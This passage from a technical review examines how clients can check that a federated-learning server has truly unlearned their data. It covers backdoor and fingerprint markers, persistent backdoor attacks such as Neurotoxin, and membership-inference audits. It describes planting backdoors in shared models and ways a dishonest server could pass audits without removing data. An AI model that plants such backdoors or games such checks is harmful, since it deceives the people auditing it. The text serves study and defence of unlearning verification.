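A marker can also fade without any unlearning by the server. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time shortly after marking in the aggregation experiment, and 30.4 per cent of the time at the end of training without unlearning. If the two runs are comparable, ordinary training reduced the success rate by about 54 points. A client that waited until the end and took a 50-point drop as confirmation would have wrongly concluded that its data had been removed. A longer checking period is meant to make the client more certain, but it also gives the marker more time to fade, so the client has to know how fast the marker normally fades before it can interpret the result.

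### Scale-to-unlearn and the model from round 40

The combination that Gao and colleagues recommend could remove the marker while leaving most of the data's influence in place. When the server applies scale-to-unlearn, it multiplies the departing client's update by a small factor $\alpha$. It also replaces every other selected client's update with the difference between an old global model and the current one, multiplied by a factor $\beta$. The old model dates from the round in which unlearning first became available. Gao and colleagues use it as a rough stand-in for the other clients' current local models, reasoning that a converged model changes little within a few rounds.

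In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the old model came from round 40 and the server unlearned at round 120, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. Suppose the departing client is one of the ten selected, and let $v$ be its new local model. Putting these values into the formula as the 2022 version prints it, with plain averaging, gives:

$$w_{121} = w_{120} + \frac{1}{10}\Big[0.1\,(v - w_{120}) + 9\,(w_{40} - w_{120})\Big]$$

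$$w_{121} = 0.9\,w_{40} + 0.09\,w_{120} + 0.01\,v$$

Since $v$ is one round of local training away from $w_{120}$, the new model is about 0.9 times the model from round 40 plus 0.1 times the current one, so the server mostly restores the model from 80 rounds earlier.

The marker entered the model at round 110, so the round-40 model, which makes up nine tenths of the new model, doesn't contain it. But the round-40 model does contain whatever it had learned from the client by then. With 10 of 100 clients selected at random each round, the client would have taken part in about four of the first 40 rounds, and the formula doesn't remove those contributions.

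As an invented example, suppose influence adds up, and the client's data had an influence of 10 on the model at round 40 and 12 at round 120, while the marker's influence rose from 0 to 10. After scale-to-unlearn, the marker's influence is down to 1, a drop of 90 per cent, but the data's influence is still 10.2, a drop of only 15 per cent.

Influence in a neural network doesn't add up this neatly, and this is arithmetic on a published formula, which may not describe what the code did. One reason to doubt the formulas is that the one for added noise, with the settings listed for CIFAR-10, contains no noise. It only makes the client's update about 10 per cent larger, which can't have moved the model by 334. The settings also include a global learning rate that the averaging formula omits. Its value for CIFAR-10 is 1, which changes nothing if the server multiplies the average by it. But some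 federated systems divide by the total number of clients instead of the number selected. With 100 clients, the new model would then be only about 0.09 of the round-40 model and 0.91 of the current one, and most of the marker would remain, along with the data.

Scale-to-unlearn required 44 megabytes of server storage, about the size of one copy of the CIFAR-10 model, as one would expect if the server kept the model from round 40. It also moved the parameters by 3.5, more than twice as far as ordinary training. That is consistent with a long step back, but we can't tell how long the step was without knowing the distance between the models from rounds 40 and 120.

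Gao and colleagues have two answers to the worry that early influence survives. One is their argument for the free stage, that later training often overwrites early memories. If so, the round-40 model would retain little from the client's first few rounds. They offer no direct test of this, though, and their own experiment on leaving without unlearning seems to point the other way. It reports separate results for the round in which the client left and for the end of training. For CIFAR-10, the only schedule in which those rounds differ is an early departure, with unlearning set for round 40 and leaving for round 100. The client in that experiment therefore probably contributed only early on, and yet they concluded that the final model still remembered its data. (As noted above, the figures don't prove that either.)

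Their other answer is a correlation between the global model's performance on the markers and its performance on the client's data as a whole, which they tracked for up to ten rounds before and after unlearning. The two moved closely together for every kind of marker except the backdoor. They conclude that the loss of the markers largely reflects how far the server is unlearning the data.

However, Gao and colleagues measured the correlation between markers and data only under retraining. When the server resets the whole model, performance on both collapses and then recovers, so they would almost inevitably move together. The paper's other results suggest that this is not the case for scale-to-unlearn. The erroneous-memory markers changed strongly, while the four metrics on the client's own data barely changed. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that markers are more sensitive than ordinary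 data, but the same result would appear if the server had removed the marker and left the data's influence behind. Distinguishing these explanations would require fully training a retrained model and comparing it, on the client's data, with the models before and after unlearning.

Studies that did compare unlearned models with fully retrained ones give some reason to take the second explanation seriously. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used several unlearning methods to remove a whole class from non-federated image classifiers. It compared them with ten models trained without that class, using the layer just before the output, which holds the network's internal description of an image. One method, SSD, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0 and kept 97.4 per cent accuracy on the rest, which looks like complete success. But on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its internal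 descriptions of the forgotten class scored 0.60 against the retrained models. Another retrained model scored 0.80, and the original model, before unlearning, scored 0.58.

By that measure, SSD had changed little except the model's answers. Yong and colleagues then took models that appeared to have forgotten the class and trained them on a small part of the deleted data. They report that the remaining traces made the class easier to recover. They add that falling within the normal range of retrained models doesn't certify that a model is free of such traces.

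*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) found leftover class information in vertical federated learning, a different kind of federated learning from VeriFi's. In the vertical kind, the parties hold different features of the same records, as when a bank and a shop know different things about the same customers. Running the unlearning for longer didn't solve the problem on any of three datasets, and no setting removed the leftover information while keeping the model useful. The information also persisted when the features were split among two, four or eight parties.

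Both studies concern whole classes, which leave a much larger imprint than one client's share of every class, so they can't tell a VeriFi client how much of its own data remains. But they do show that a model's answers can change completely while much of what produced them stays where it was, and a marker is a test of answers. (Model embedding, which reads the parameters directly, is the exception, but it finds only the bits that the client put there.)

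The marker's disappearance is decent evidence that the server acted to remove it if the client saw a strong marker before the request, knows how fast such markers fade, and finds that the model still works on records it never trained on. How much of the older data was removed with it depends on the unlearning method. The client can test the model only while it has access, so the data's influence can return after that without the client finding out.

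## Checks after the client has left: BAFV and later marking schemes

VeriFi's check ends at an agreed round, after which the client leaves. The other clients keep training, so the model in use a year later may be many versions newer than the one the client tested. The server may still have been unlearning when the client left, or may later restore an old copy of the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Continuous Verification Mechanism for Clients in Federated Unlearning* that none of the existing checks serves a client that has quit. Jeong and colleagues point out that clients often drop out because of unstable network connections, and argue that the model should completely unlearn their data even then.

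A client that wants to verify removal after leaving needs access to the current model. If the model runs a phone keyboard, a former client can query it like any other user, but a hospital that has left a consortium may have no way to reach the consortium's private model. The kind of access also limits the choice of marker. The client can check a backdoor using only the model's answers, so this marker can work through a public product. It needs the loss to check erroneous-memory markers and the parameters to check a string embedded in them.

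The client also needs a marker that would still be there if the server had done nothing.

### When a marker fades on its own

After a client leaves, nobody trains the model on that client's trigger any more. As the remaining clients' updates change the same parameters, the link between the trigger and its target label weakens. Jeong and colleagues therefore warn that researchers who test unlearning with simple backdoors may be unable to tell whether the unlearning worked or the backdoor faded by itself. Researchers can train another model to find out, but a departed client can't.

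As an invented example, suppose a client's trigger succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the client leaves, and would succeed 10 per cent of the time in a model that had never trained on it. Each further round of training removes 5 per cent of whatever excess over 10 per cent is left. If the server doesn't unlearn, the success rate after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t = 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.95^{\,t}$$

The client runs the same test as in the Athena example, sending 20 queries and accusing the server if 8 or more succeed.

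| Rounds since the client left | Trigger success without unlearning | Chance of false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | negligible |
| 10 | 58% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 39% | 46% |
| 30 | 27% | 85% |
| 50 | 16% | 99% |

An honest server passes this test 99.96 per cent of the time in any round. After 50 rounds, a server that ignored the removal request passes 99 per cent of the time, so the test can barely distinguish the two.

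An experimenter can measure the fading by running the same federation twice from the round of the request, for the same number of rounds, and skipping the unlearning in one run. In the example, 20 rounds later the trigger would succeed 10 per cent of the time in the run with unlearning and 39 per cent in the run without it, and the difference would be the effect of unlearning. An experimenter who only compared the model before unlearning with the model 20 rounds afterwards would wrongly attribute the whole fall from 90 per cent to unlearning.

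A client in a live federation has no second run, but it could estimate the fading before it asks for removal by planting the trigger, ceasing to train on it and watching for ten rounds. Here it would see a fall from 90 to 58 per cent, calculate the fading as 5 per cent per round, and predict 39 per cent for round 20. About 60 queries would then be enough to tell 39 from 10 per cent, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent and a false-acceptance rate of about 1 per cent. By round 50 the client would need about 900 queries and would have to know the 10 per cent very precisely. The prediction also fails if the fading speeds up, for instance because new clients join.

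Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, largely avoided the problem by measuring early. In their method, the departing client runs training in reverse. The researchers tested the backdoor after one further round of ordinary federated training, and compared the result with the global model before unlearning and with a fully retrained model. On every dataset, the backdoor's success had fallen to about the level of the retrained model. One round leaves little time for fading, so unlearning probably explains most of the fall. This is good evidence about the method, but a client that comes back after 50 rounds can't test that early.

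Another way to avoid the ambiguity is to reverse the signal. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* describes a backdoor that stays inactive while certain samples are in the training data and starts to work once the provider has removed them. If the backdoor fades, the client sees no signal and distrusts an honest server, which is safer than trusting a dishonest one. However, successful unlearning leaves the model with a working backdoor.

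### BAFV's persistent backdoor

Chen and colleagues designed Backdoor Attack-based Forgetting Verification (BAFV), which embeds a persistent marker for a client that proposes to leave, so that the client can still check the model a relatively long time after leaving. They report that BAFV maintained the model's accuracy and let clients continue checking across a range of datasets and federated unlearning settings. They have published their code.

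Slower fading would make a false acceptance much less likely. If the trigger in the example lost 1 per cent of its excess per round instead of 5, it would still succeed 58 per cent of the time after 50 rounds, and the chance of a false acceptance would be about 3 per cent instead of 99.

Long-lasting backdoors already exist as attacks. Jeong and colleagues recommend two of them, constrain-and-scale and Neurotoxin, for testing unlearning methods, and found only one study that had used them. In constrain-and-scale, the attacker keeps its update looking normal and enlarges it so that it survives averaging. Neurotoxin places the backdoor in parameters that other clients' updates barely change, so later training does little to overwrite it.

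The marker has to survive ordinary training but disappear after unlearning, and these requirements can conflict. Retraining from scratch removes even a persistent marker, because the marked update never enters the new model. But many approximate methods rely partly on further ordinary training, which a persistent marker is designed to survive. The marker might therefore outlast the influence of the client's genuine data, and the client would then distrust a server that had removed that influence. VeriFi's markers raised the opposite concern, that the marker would disappear while the data's influence remained.

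Even a persistent backdoor may disappear while the model keeps some of what it learned from the client's genuine records. Jeong and colleagues describe a method where the server subtracts the departing client's past updates, then repairs the damaged model by training it to imitate the old global model. The data for this step don't contain the trigger, so the repaired model doesn't learn the backdoor. But it may still learn some of what the old model had learned from the client's genuine records. A client that tested only its trigger would conclude that its data was gone, even if some of its influence remained.

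The remaining clients have to use a backdoored model, and a longer-lasting backdoor exposes them for longer to the risk that Gao and colleagues warned of. BAFV's reported accuracy doesn't show how serious this risk is, because ordinary test data don't contain the trigger. If unlearning fails, the remaining clients can't easily remove the backdoor, since only the departed client knows the trigger. If 20 clients leave over the years, the model could end up with 20 backdoors. A server that accepts backdoored updates also has no obvious way to tell an honest client from an attacker that announces its departure to plant a backdoor.

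### PrivEraserVerify's fingerprints

*PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026) uses fingerprints instead of backdoors. From the start of training, each client adds a fingerprint to its updates, a small perturbation that shouldn't interfere with learning. After unlearning, the client queries the model with marked data and computes an influence score for its fingerprint. If the score is below a threshold, the client accepts that the server has removed its contribution. Other clients can also run the check, which could help a client that has lost access to the model, provided it trusts them with its fingerprint.

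The paper doesn't explain how a client constructs the perturbation, how it computes the influence score, or what the threshold is. It also isn't clear why a perturbation of the updates should be detectable when the client queries the model with marked data.

Goswami and colleagues simulated a federation of 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each of 200 rounds, on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and chest X-rays. They mention ten clients per dataset for the verification, and report that the target client's fingerprint was added during training, removed during unlearning and absent afterwards. A figure shows the output "no fingerprint". They give no score from before unlearning, no error rates and no test against a server that skipped the unlearning, so their results don't rule out a check that outputs "no fingerprint" for every model.

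The missing test matters more because the unlearning procedure might hide a fingerprint even if the client's contribution stayed in the model. The server rebuilds the model from stored updates and adds random noise to them. It may store updates only once every ten rounds, in which case at most 20 of the 200 training rounds enter the rebuilt model. If a faulty server did all this but failed to delete the departing client's updates, the skipped rounds and the noise might hide the fingerprint, and the check could pass.

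If the server does delete the client's updates, the fingerprint in them goes too. But the remaining clients' stored updates still carry some of the departing client's influence, as in the three-client example. The noise should mask this leftover influence, but the fingerprint check can't show whether it does. (Goswami and colleagues also report that their unlearning is about two to three times as fast as retraining, and claim a formal privacy guarantee for it.)

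### SMS and what a federation would need

The client adds a fingerprint or trigger alongside its data, and the server may remove that marker separately. In *SMS* ("self-supervised model seeding"), Wang and colleagues try to tie the marker to the genuine records. They designed the scheme for a company that collects its users' data and trains the model centrally.

Each user blends a faint secret pattern, the seed, into their own images and leaves the labels unchanged. The company then trains one network both to classify the images and to reconstruct them, seed included. The two tasks share most of their layers, so learning to reconstruct the images also changes the layers used to classify them. The user separately trains a small verifier to recognise the seed, using their images with and without it. To check the model, the user submits a seeded image and uses the verifier to test whether the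 seed appears in the reconstruction.

In the main tests, seeded images made up 0.6 per cent of the training data. Wang and colleagues compared the original model with models produced by two exact unlearning methods, full retraining and SISA. SISA splits the data into separate parts (here five) and retrains only the sub-models affected by a deletion.

| Dataset | Seed found in original model | After retraining | After SISA | Extra training time for SMS |
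|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR10 | 97.67% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| CelebA (faces) | 95.38% | 2.05% | 3.41% | 40% |

PrivEraserVerify lacks this comparison. The seed is present when the company has kept the data and almost entirely absent from a retrained model. Classification accuracy was slightly higher with seeds than without. But the comparison includes no later training by other users, so it doesn't show how long a seed would last.

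Wang and colleagues go further and argue that when the seed disappears, the model has forgotten the whole record. Let $x$ be the genuine image, $s$ the seed, $x_s$ the seeded image, $y$ its label and $z$ the network's internal description of it. $H$ measures an amount of information and $I$ the information that two things share. Their argument rests on

$$I(z;y) \le H(y) \ll I(z;x_s), \qquad H(x_s) \approx H(x) + H(s \mid x)$$

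The label of a ten-class image contains at most about 3.3 bits of information, far less than the image does. A backdoor links a trigger to a label, so a server only has to break that link to remove the backdoor. A network that reconstructs the seeded image has to store much more information, and Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the seed requires removing the network's richer features too.

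The inequality shows that the network holds a lot of information about the image, but not that all of it must be removed at once. On the right-hand side, the seed adds its own term, $H(s \mid x)$, and an approximate method could remove the seed's information while leaving much of $H(x)$ in place. Retraining removes the seed and the image together, so SMS can check the deletion of individual records, which is its main advantage over backdoors.

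A federation could keep part of the scheme unchanged, because users already add the seeds and train the verifiers on their own machines. The joint training would have to move from the server to the clients. All clients, including those that never intend to leave, would have to agree on the two-task network before training starts and spend extra time training. SMS users also send the server the records they want it to unlearn, but a federation's server would need an unlearning method that works from updates.

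The seed would also have to survive averaging. In a federation of 100 clients with equal shares, each client holds 1 per cent of the data, so a client would have to seed 60 per cent of its records to reach 0.6 per cent of the total. If the server picks ten clients per round, the model trains on those records in only one round in ten on average, whereas SMS's central model trained on them in every pass. The correct labels might make a seeded update look less suspicious to Krum or Median than a backdoored one, but that would need testing.

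A client could check after leaving only if the remaining clients kept training on the reconstruction task and the server let former clients see the reconstructions. An ordinary product returns a label or a suggested word, so the server would have to run a special service for former clients. A network trained to reproduce its inputs might also reveal more about the remaining clients' records to anyone who can query it. Even with this service, the seed could fade once its owner stopped training on it, so the client would need to compare the result with that of a model that had not undergone unlearning, as with a backdoor.

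## Membership-inference audits

A client that never planted a marker can still test the model on its own records. A model usually has a lower loss on records it trained on than on similar records it didn't, and membership inference uses this difference to tell them apart. To check for deletion, the client runs the test before and after requesting removal. If the server has removed the client's records, the test should flag about as many of them as it would in a model retrained without them. The client has no easy way to find out that number, which causes most of the problems with these audits.

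### From a loss threshold to reference models

The simplest test flags a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. It makes errors because some records are easier to predict than others. Suppose a model trained on neither of two photographs has a loss of 0.05 on a sharp picture of a cat and 2.5 on a blurred one. After training on both, its losses are 0.04 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 flags only the sharp picture both before and after training, so the test can't show whether the model trained on either picture.

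A reference model that didn't train on the record gives the tester something to compare with. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, write the comparison as a log-ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{audited model})}{P(x \mid \text{reference model})}$$

For a classifier, $P$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, $\Lambda$ is the reference model's loss minus the audited model's. $\Lambda$ is 0.01 for the sharp picture and 2.1 for the blurred one. The blurred picture is therefore good evidence that the audited model trained on it, but the sharp one is useless as evidence because any decent model gets it right.

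The better-known attacks, such as LiRA and RMIA, use shadow models as references. The tester trains these models on similar data to imitate the audited model. Less compute-intensive methods use no shadow models and instead estimate a separate threshold for each record from data the audited model never trained on.

Chen and colleagues separate two situations that earlier comparisons had mixed up. In "audit mode", the tester knows which records were in the training data and can choose the settings that work best. In "attack mode", the tester has only similar data and has to guess the settings. They found that an attack's performance depends heavily on the mode and the method of counting errors. They also cite work showing that attacks with similar overall success often pick out entirely different records. A report that "membership inference found nothing" therefore means little unless we know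 which attack the tester used and how they set it up.

A departing client fits neither mode. It knows its records were in the old model, so it can tune an attack there, but it doesn't know whether they are still in the new one. It also has only its own data for training shadow models. At the least, it should choose the attack and settings before the server unlearns anything. If it tried several attacks afterwards, it could pick the one that gave the answer it expected.

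### A fixed threshold in a graph federation

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Federated Unlearning for Privacy Preservation*, used a fixed threshold in a simulated federation of ten clients. Each client held part of a graph, a set of linked items. In three of the four datasets, the items were scientific papers linked by citations, and the model had to predict each paper's topic. The fourth dataset, Tolokers, came from a crowdsourcing platform. All ten clients took part in each of the 30 training rounds, and the server then had to unlearn one client.

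Ma and colleagues first fit a threshold $\tau_{\text{pre}}$ on the model from before unlearning. They choose it so that the departing client's records tend to fall below it, while artificial records generated from other clients' data tend to fall above it. They then keep the threshold fixed. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the membership rate is the share of the client's records, $D_{\text{tgt}}$, with a loss $\ell$ below the threshold:

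$$\text{MIA}(\theta;\tau_{\text{pre}}) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{tgt}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{tgt}}} \mathbb{1}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta) < \tau_{\text{pre}}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for each record that meets the condition and 0 for the rest. If 12 of 200 records have a loss below the threshold, the rate is 6 per cent.

The paper's own unlearning method, FedGCV, raises the model's loss on the departing client's data while trying not to harm performance on everyone else's. The results, with accuracy in brackets, were:

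| Dataset | Accuracy before unlearning | Retrained model: records flagged | FedGCV: records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.42% | 3.70% (68.67%) | 5.56% (79.41%) |
| CiteSeer | 70.14% | 0.00% (61.83%) | 7.94% (69.07%) |
| PubMed | 86.52% | 0.52% (85.73%) | 3.66% (83.35%) |
| Tolokers | 78.10% | 2.89% (76.58%) | 0.18% (69.17%) |

The test flagged almost no records in the retrained models, so a target close to zero was about right in this federation. The test could also detect failed unlearning, at least on Cora and CiteSeer, where a method that adds noise to the training updates left 87 and 89 per cent of the records flagged, respectively. On PubMed and Tolokers, no method left more than about 11 per cent flagged. The main results don't include the rate before unlearning, so we can't tell whether the methods worked well on these two datasets or the test would have flagged few records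 even before unlearning.

FedGCV's low membership rates are weak evidence of removal because Ma and colleagues trained it against the same threshold that the test uses. During unlearning, they push the loss on the client's records above $\tau_{\text{pre}}$ by a margin of 0.5, and the membership rate is the share of those records with loss below $\tau_{\text{pre}}$. On Tolokers, this brought the rate down to 0.18 per cent, compared with 2.89 per cent for the retrained model. That is an overshoot relative to the retrained model, although Ma and colleagues treat lower rates as better. A model that does unusually badly on one client's records still contains information about which records those were.

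The accuracy figures are more worrying. On Cora, FedGCV is almost 11 points more accurate than the retrained model, probably because of what the server does after unlearning. It replaces the departed client with a "virtual client", an artificial graph generated from that client's data, and trains with it for five more rounds. The graph copies the average and spread of the client's features and the broad structure of its links. Without the virtual client, accuracy on Cora was only 65.37 per cent.

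Some of the improvement may come from the extra rounds, but the rest presumably comes from what the virtual client preserves from the departed client. The method preserves this deliberately, and Ma and colleagues argue that it reveals none of the client's actual records. Still, the model benefits from the departed client as a retrained model wouldn't, so the removal isn't complete in the sense used here. The membership rate can't show this because it measures only the loss on individual records.

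The test samples may also be small. Most of the Cora percentages are multiples of 1/54, which suggests a test on 54 records. The retrained model and FedGCV would then differ by only one flagged record, two against three.

A departing client couldn't run this test by itself, because fitting the threshold requires artificial records based on other clients' data, data the client doesn't have.

### When retraining hardly changes the result

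Gao and colleagues got a very different result in VeriFi's federation of 100 clients. They used the final global model as its own shadow model, with the federation's training data as known members and its test data as known non-members. This gave the test far more information than any one client would have. After each unlearning method, they measured the share of the departing client's records that the test flagged as members, and compared it with the share flagged when the client had never left.

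Even retraining from scratch didn't clearly lower the share of the departing client's records that the attack classified as training data, and sometimes the share rose. Gao and colleagues conclude that membership inference can't verify federated unlearning. They attribute this to other clients holding similar data, which keeps the model confident on the departing client's records even when it hasn't trained on them.

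That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have repeated the comparison with records that had no close match elsewhere in the federation. The attack may also have been too weak to detect a real difference.

Ma and colleagues' federation differed from VeriFi's in ways that fit the explanation. Each client held about a tenth of the data instead of a hundredth. They also divided the graph with an algorithm that keeps closely linked items together, so the clients' data probably overlapped less than VeriFi's equal shares of the same image collection. But they used a different attack, so the two studies don't show how much of the contrast comes from overlapping data.

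For an invented example of what overlap does, suppose a client has 500 records. The test flags 60 per cent of them before deletion and would flag 58 per cent in a retrained model. If the client expects the share to drop to zero, it gets two of these three cases wrong:

| What the server does | Share flagged | Verdict if the target is zero | Verdict if the target is 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | fail | fail, if the client can detect 2 points |
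| Retrains without the client | 58% | fail | pass |
| Raises the loss on the client's records until none is flagged | 0% | pass | fail |

With a target of zero, the honest server fails and the only server that passes is the one that tampered with the client's records.

Even if the client knew that the right target was exactly 58 per cent and its records were independent, it would need about 3,700 of them to tell 60 from 58 per cent with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of a false acceptance, and it has only 500. The share in a retrained model also varies from one training run to the next, perhaps by more than 2 percentage points.

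Most of the flagged records in this example are easy ones that any model would get right. The 2-point difference comes from a few records, perhaps ten, that the model handles well only because it trained on them, and averaging over all the records obscures this. A test that compares the model's result on each record with a reference model's result would focus on those few. But the right reference here is the retrained model, trained only on the other clients' data, and the client can't build it.

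The obvious substitutes for a model trained only on the other 99 clients' data are biased. The client could train a reference model on half of its 500 records and measure the loss on the other half. But a model trained on 250 records would be much worse than one trained on the other clients' data, so the reference losses would be too high. The global model's losses on all the client's records would look low by comparison, and the client would wrongly conclude that an honest server had not removed its data. A client that joined late could instead use the first global model it downloaded, which had never trained on its data. But that model is out of date, and anything the federation has learned since would look like the influence of the client's data.

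### Control records withheld at random

The client can get a fair comparison without a reference model by randomly setting aside some of its records before training and never training on them. These records serve as controls. A model retrained without the client's data has trained on neither the controls nor the client's other records, so it should perform equally well on both groups. Any similar data that other clients hold should improve performance on both equally.

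Take a pool of 21 records, from which the client picks one at random to train on and keeps the other 20 as controls. After deletion, it ranks all 21 by loss. If $c$ controls have a loss no higher than the trained record's, the p-value, the chance of a rank at least this low in a retrained model, is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{21}$$

In a model retrained without the client's data, the trained record is equally likely to take any place when it and the 20 controls are ranked by loss, because only a random draw distinguishes it from them. The probability that it has the lowest loss is therefore 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. This probability does not depend on the model or on how much the clients' data overlap, so it is much safer to use than a threshold taken from another experiment.

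But 1/21 is also the smallest p-value possible with 20 controls. To keep false alarms to 0.1 per cent, the limit Athena used, the client would need 999 controls for its one trained record.

Dividing the pool more evenly is far more efficient. With ten trained records and ten controls, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten to train on, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/184,756. The client calculates the difference in average loss between the two groups and checks how many of the other divisions give a difference at least as large. The records don't have to be independent of each other, because the test relies only on the client's random choice of which records to train on.

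If other clients hold many records similar to those in the pool, the model will do well on both trained records and controls, and the test will detect no difference between them even before deletion. The client should therefore fill the pool with unusual records, such as those on which the current global model has a high loss, before making the random draw. A hospital should also draw patients rather than individual scans, because otherwise one scan of a patient may end up among the controls and another in the training data, which makes the control look like a trained record.

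A client that has already trained on all its records has none left to hold out as controls. It could use newly collected records instead, but these might come from a different scanner or season, in which case a difference in loss would not prove that the model had trained on the older records. As with a trigger, passing the test after deletion is evidence of removal only if the same test clearly detected the data beforehand.

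A server that knows which records the client trained on can also cheat by raising the model's loss on them until it matches the loss on the controls, without removing any other trace of them. If the server raises the loss too far, the trained records end up with a higher loss than the controls, as may have happened on Tolokers. To catch this, the client has to test for differences in both directions. With one trained record and 20 controls, this doubles the smallest possible p-value from 1/21 to 2/21.

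The main limit of controls is that they can only show what the model memorised about individual records. Suppose one hospital is the only client with scans of children. The global model learns from it how to read children's scans, which improves performance on the hospital's controls as much as on its training records. If the server ignores the deletion request, the model still reads both groups well, and the test may find no difference between them. The hospital would see its influence disappear only if the losses on both groups rose, and it does not know how large that rise should be. This is a serious gap for a client that wants all its influence removed, because most of that influence may be what the model could learn only from that client.

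### Scoring how completely each record is gone

Researchers have proposed several audits that go beyond flagging records one by one. The three below come with experiments on centrally trained models, not federated ones. (Chen and colleagues' framework likewise assumes a single model trained on a single private dataset.)

*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a yes-or-no test doesn't suit approximate unlearning, which may remove only part of a record's influence. Its method, IAM, scores each record from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the model's answer relies only on what it learned from other data, and 1 means the model still fits the record fully. For each record, the original model sets the top of the scale, and a shadow model that never trained on the record sets the bottom.

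IAM converts the probability $p$ that a model gives to the correct label into a response, $r = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the values close to 1. Suppose the shadow model gives a record's correct label a probability of 50 per cent, the original model gives it 99 per cent and the unlearned model gives it 90 per cent. The responses are 0.37, 4.60 and 2.25, so the unlearned model is about 44 per cent of the way from the shadow model's response to the original model's. IAM refines this score by dividing the range into 100 steps, estimating how much responses vary at each step and giving more weight to the upper steps. With plain probabilities, the unlearned model would be 82 per cent of the way up the range, so these scores depend a good deal on the chosen scale.

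Wang and colleagues removed 500 random records from the training data, retrained the model, and used IAM with a single shadow model to tell removed records from kept ones. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen kept record scores higher than a randomly chosen removed one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy on new data | Kept record scores higher |
|---|---|---|
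| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 90.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 86% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 67.1% |
| Purchase | 95% | 60.5% |

The better a model performs on new data, the less a membership-inference test can detect. This may also explain part of VeriFi's negative result. Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model reached 95 per cent accuracy, and at about that accuracy even IAM does only moderately better than guessing.

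To test scores between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues needed models that had partly unlearned. They trained shadow models further on the original training data and saved 20 versions along the way, with true scores of 1/20, 2/20 and so on. IAM's rank correlation with these scores, where 1 means a perfect ordering, was 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 on CIFAR-10. RMIA, given the same original model and shadow model, scored 0.41 and −0.36. RMIA therefore tended to put the CIFAR-10 records in the wrong order, although it separated removed from kept records almost as well as IAM did. An attack that can separate the two groups may not be useful for measuring partial removal. However, the saved versions come from models learning the data, and a model that is unlearning may not pass through the same stages in reverse.

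IAM was also tested on Llama-2 7B, a language model, after it was fine-tuned on news articles. After retraining, the removed articles averaged 0.33 and the kept ones 0.84, so zero would be the wrong target score for removed data here too. When a prompt only told the model to act as if it didn't know the articles, the supposedly removed ones scored about 0.9, which correctly indicated that they hadn't been removed.

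A departing client could probably adapt IAM more easily than the other two methods. It has the old model, and the data used to train its shadow model doesn't have to match the federation's exactly. When Wang and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 model with a shadow model trained on CINIC-10, the figure in the table fell only from 67.1 to 64.8 per cent. But CINIC-10 contains all of CIFAR-10 plus other images, so the two datasets differ less than a children's hospital's data would from the rest of a consortium's. The remaining clients also have the old and new models, and comparing the two can expose the departing client's data. Gao and colleagues mention this risk of unlearning but leave it to other work.

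### Testing a whole group of records

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, raise a more basic objection to membership attacks. An attack learns to separate trained records from records the model never saw, but unlearned records may look like neither. FedGCV's records with artificially high losses are an example. An attack's failure on unlearned records therefore doesn't prove that the model has forgotten them.

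SMI treats the records as a group and works with the model's internal features, the numbers it computes from each record on the way to an answer. It assumes that the features of the unlearned records, $F_u$, are a mixture of the features of known members, $F_m$, and known non-members, $F_n$:

$$F_u \approx (1-\rho)\,F_m + \rho\,F_n$$

The auditor finds the best-fitting $\rho$ and takes it as the share forgotten. Plain SMI fits the features' means and covariances, while the SMI-M variant uses a more stable measure of the distance between distributions. Neither needs shadow models. SMI-M took about four seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with about 41 minutes to train one shadow model.

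For retrained models, $\rho$ should be 100 per cent. SMI-M gave 90 to 94 per cent in the six main settings, closer than any of the attacks Sun and colleagues compared it with. Plain SMI did worse than LiRA in three of the six. For approximate methods, SMI-M gave 55 to 69 per cent for further training on the remaining data, 33 to 45 per cent for Fisher and 62 to 78 per cent for Scrub. These figures are clearly below those for retrained models, so SMI-M does detect a difference. But an auditor who took the numbers literally would conclude that a fully retrained model still contained 6 to 10 per cent of the data.

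SMI's own objection also partly applies to SMI itself. If unlearned records look like neither members nor non-members, they aren't a mixture of the two. Because SMI's estimate must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, it can't show that a server has made the records look even less like members than non-members do.

In a federation, SMI would need records known to be in the new model's training data, and only the remaining clients have those. If the departing client's data differ from theirs, its features will differ too, whether or not the model trained on that client's data. On CINIC-10, the estimate stabilized with about 200 audited records, a number many clients could supply.

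Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, also test groups, on the idea that training on the same records leaves a shared pattern in the model's outputs. They split the group into two random halves and measure the dependence between the outputs:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{Tr}(KHLH)$$

$K$ and $L$ hold the similarities between outputs within each half of $n$ records, $H$ centres them, and $\text{Tr}$ sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The audit shuffles one half 200 times to get a range of values. It repeats this for a group of records that the model certainly trained on and a group that it certainly didn't, then matches the tested records to the group whose values are closer to theirs.

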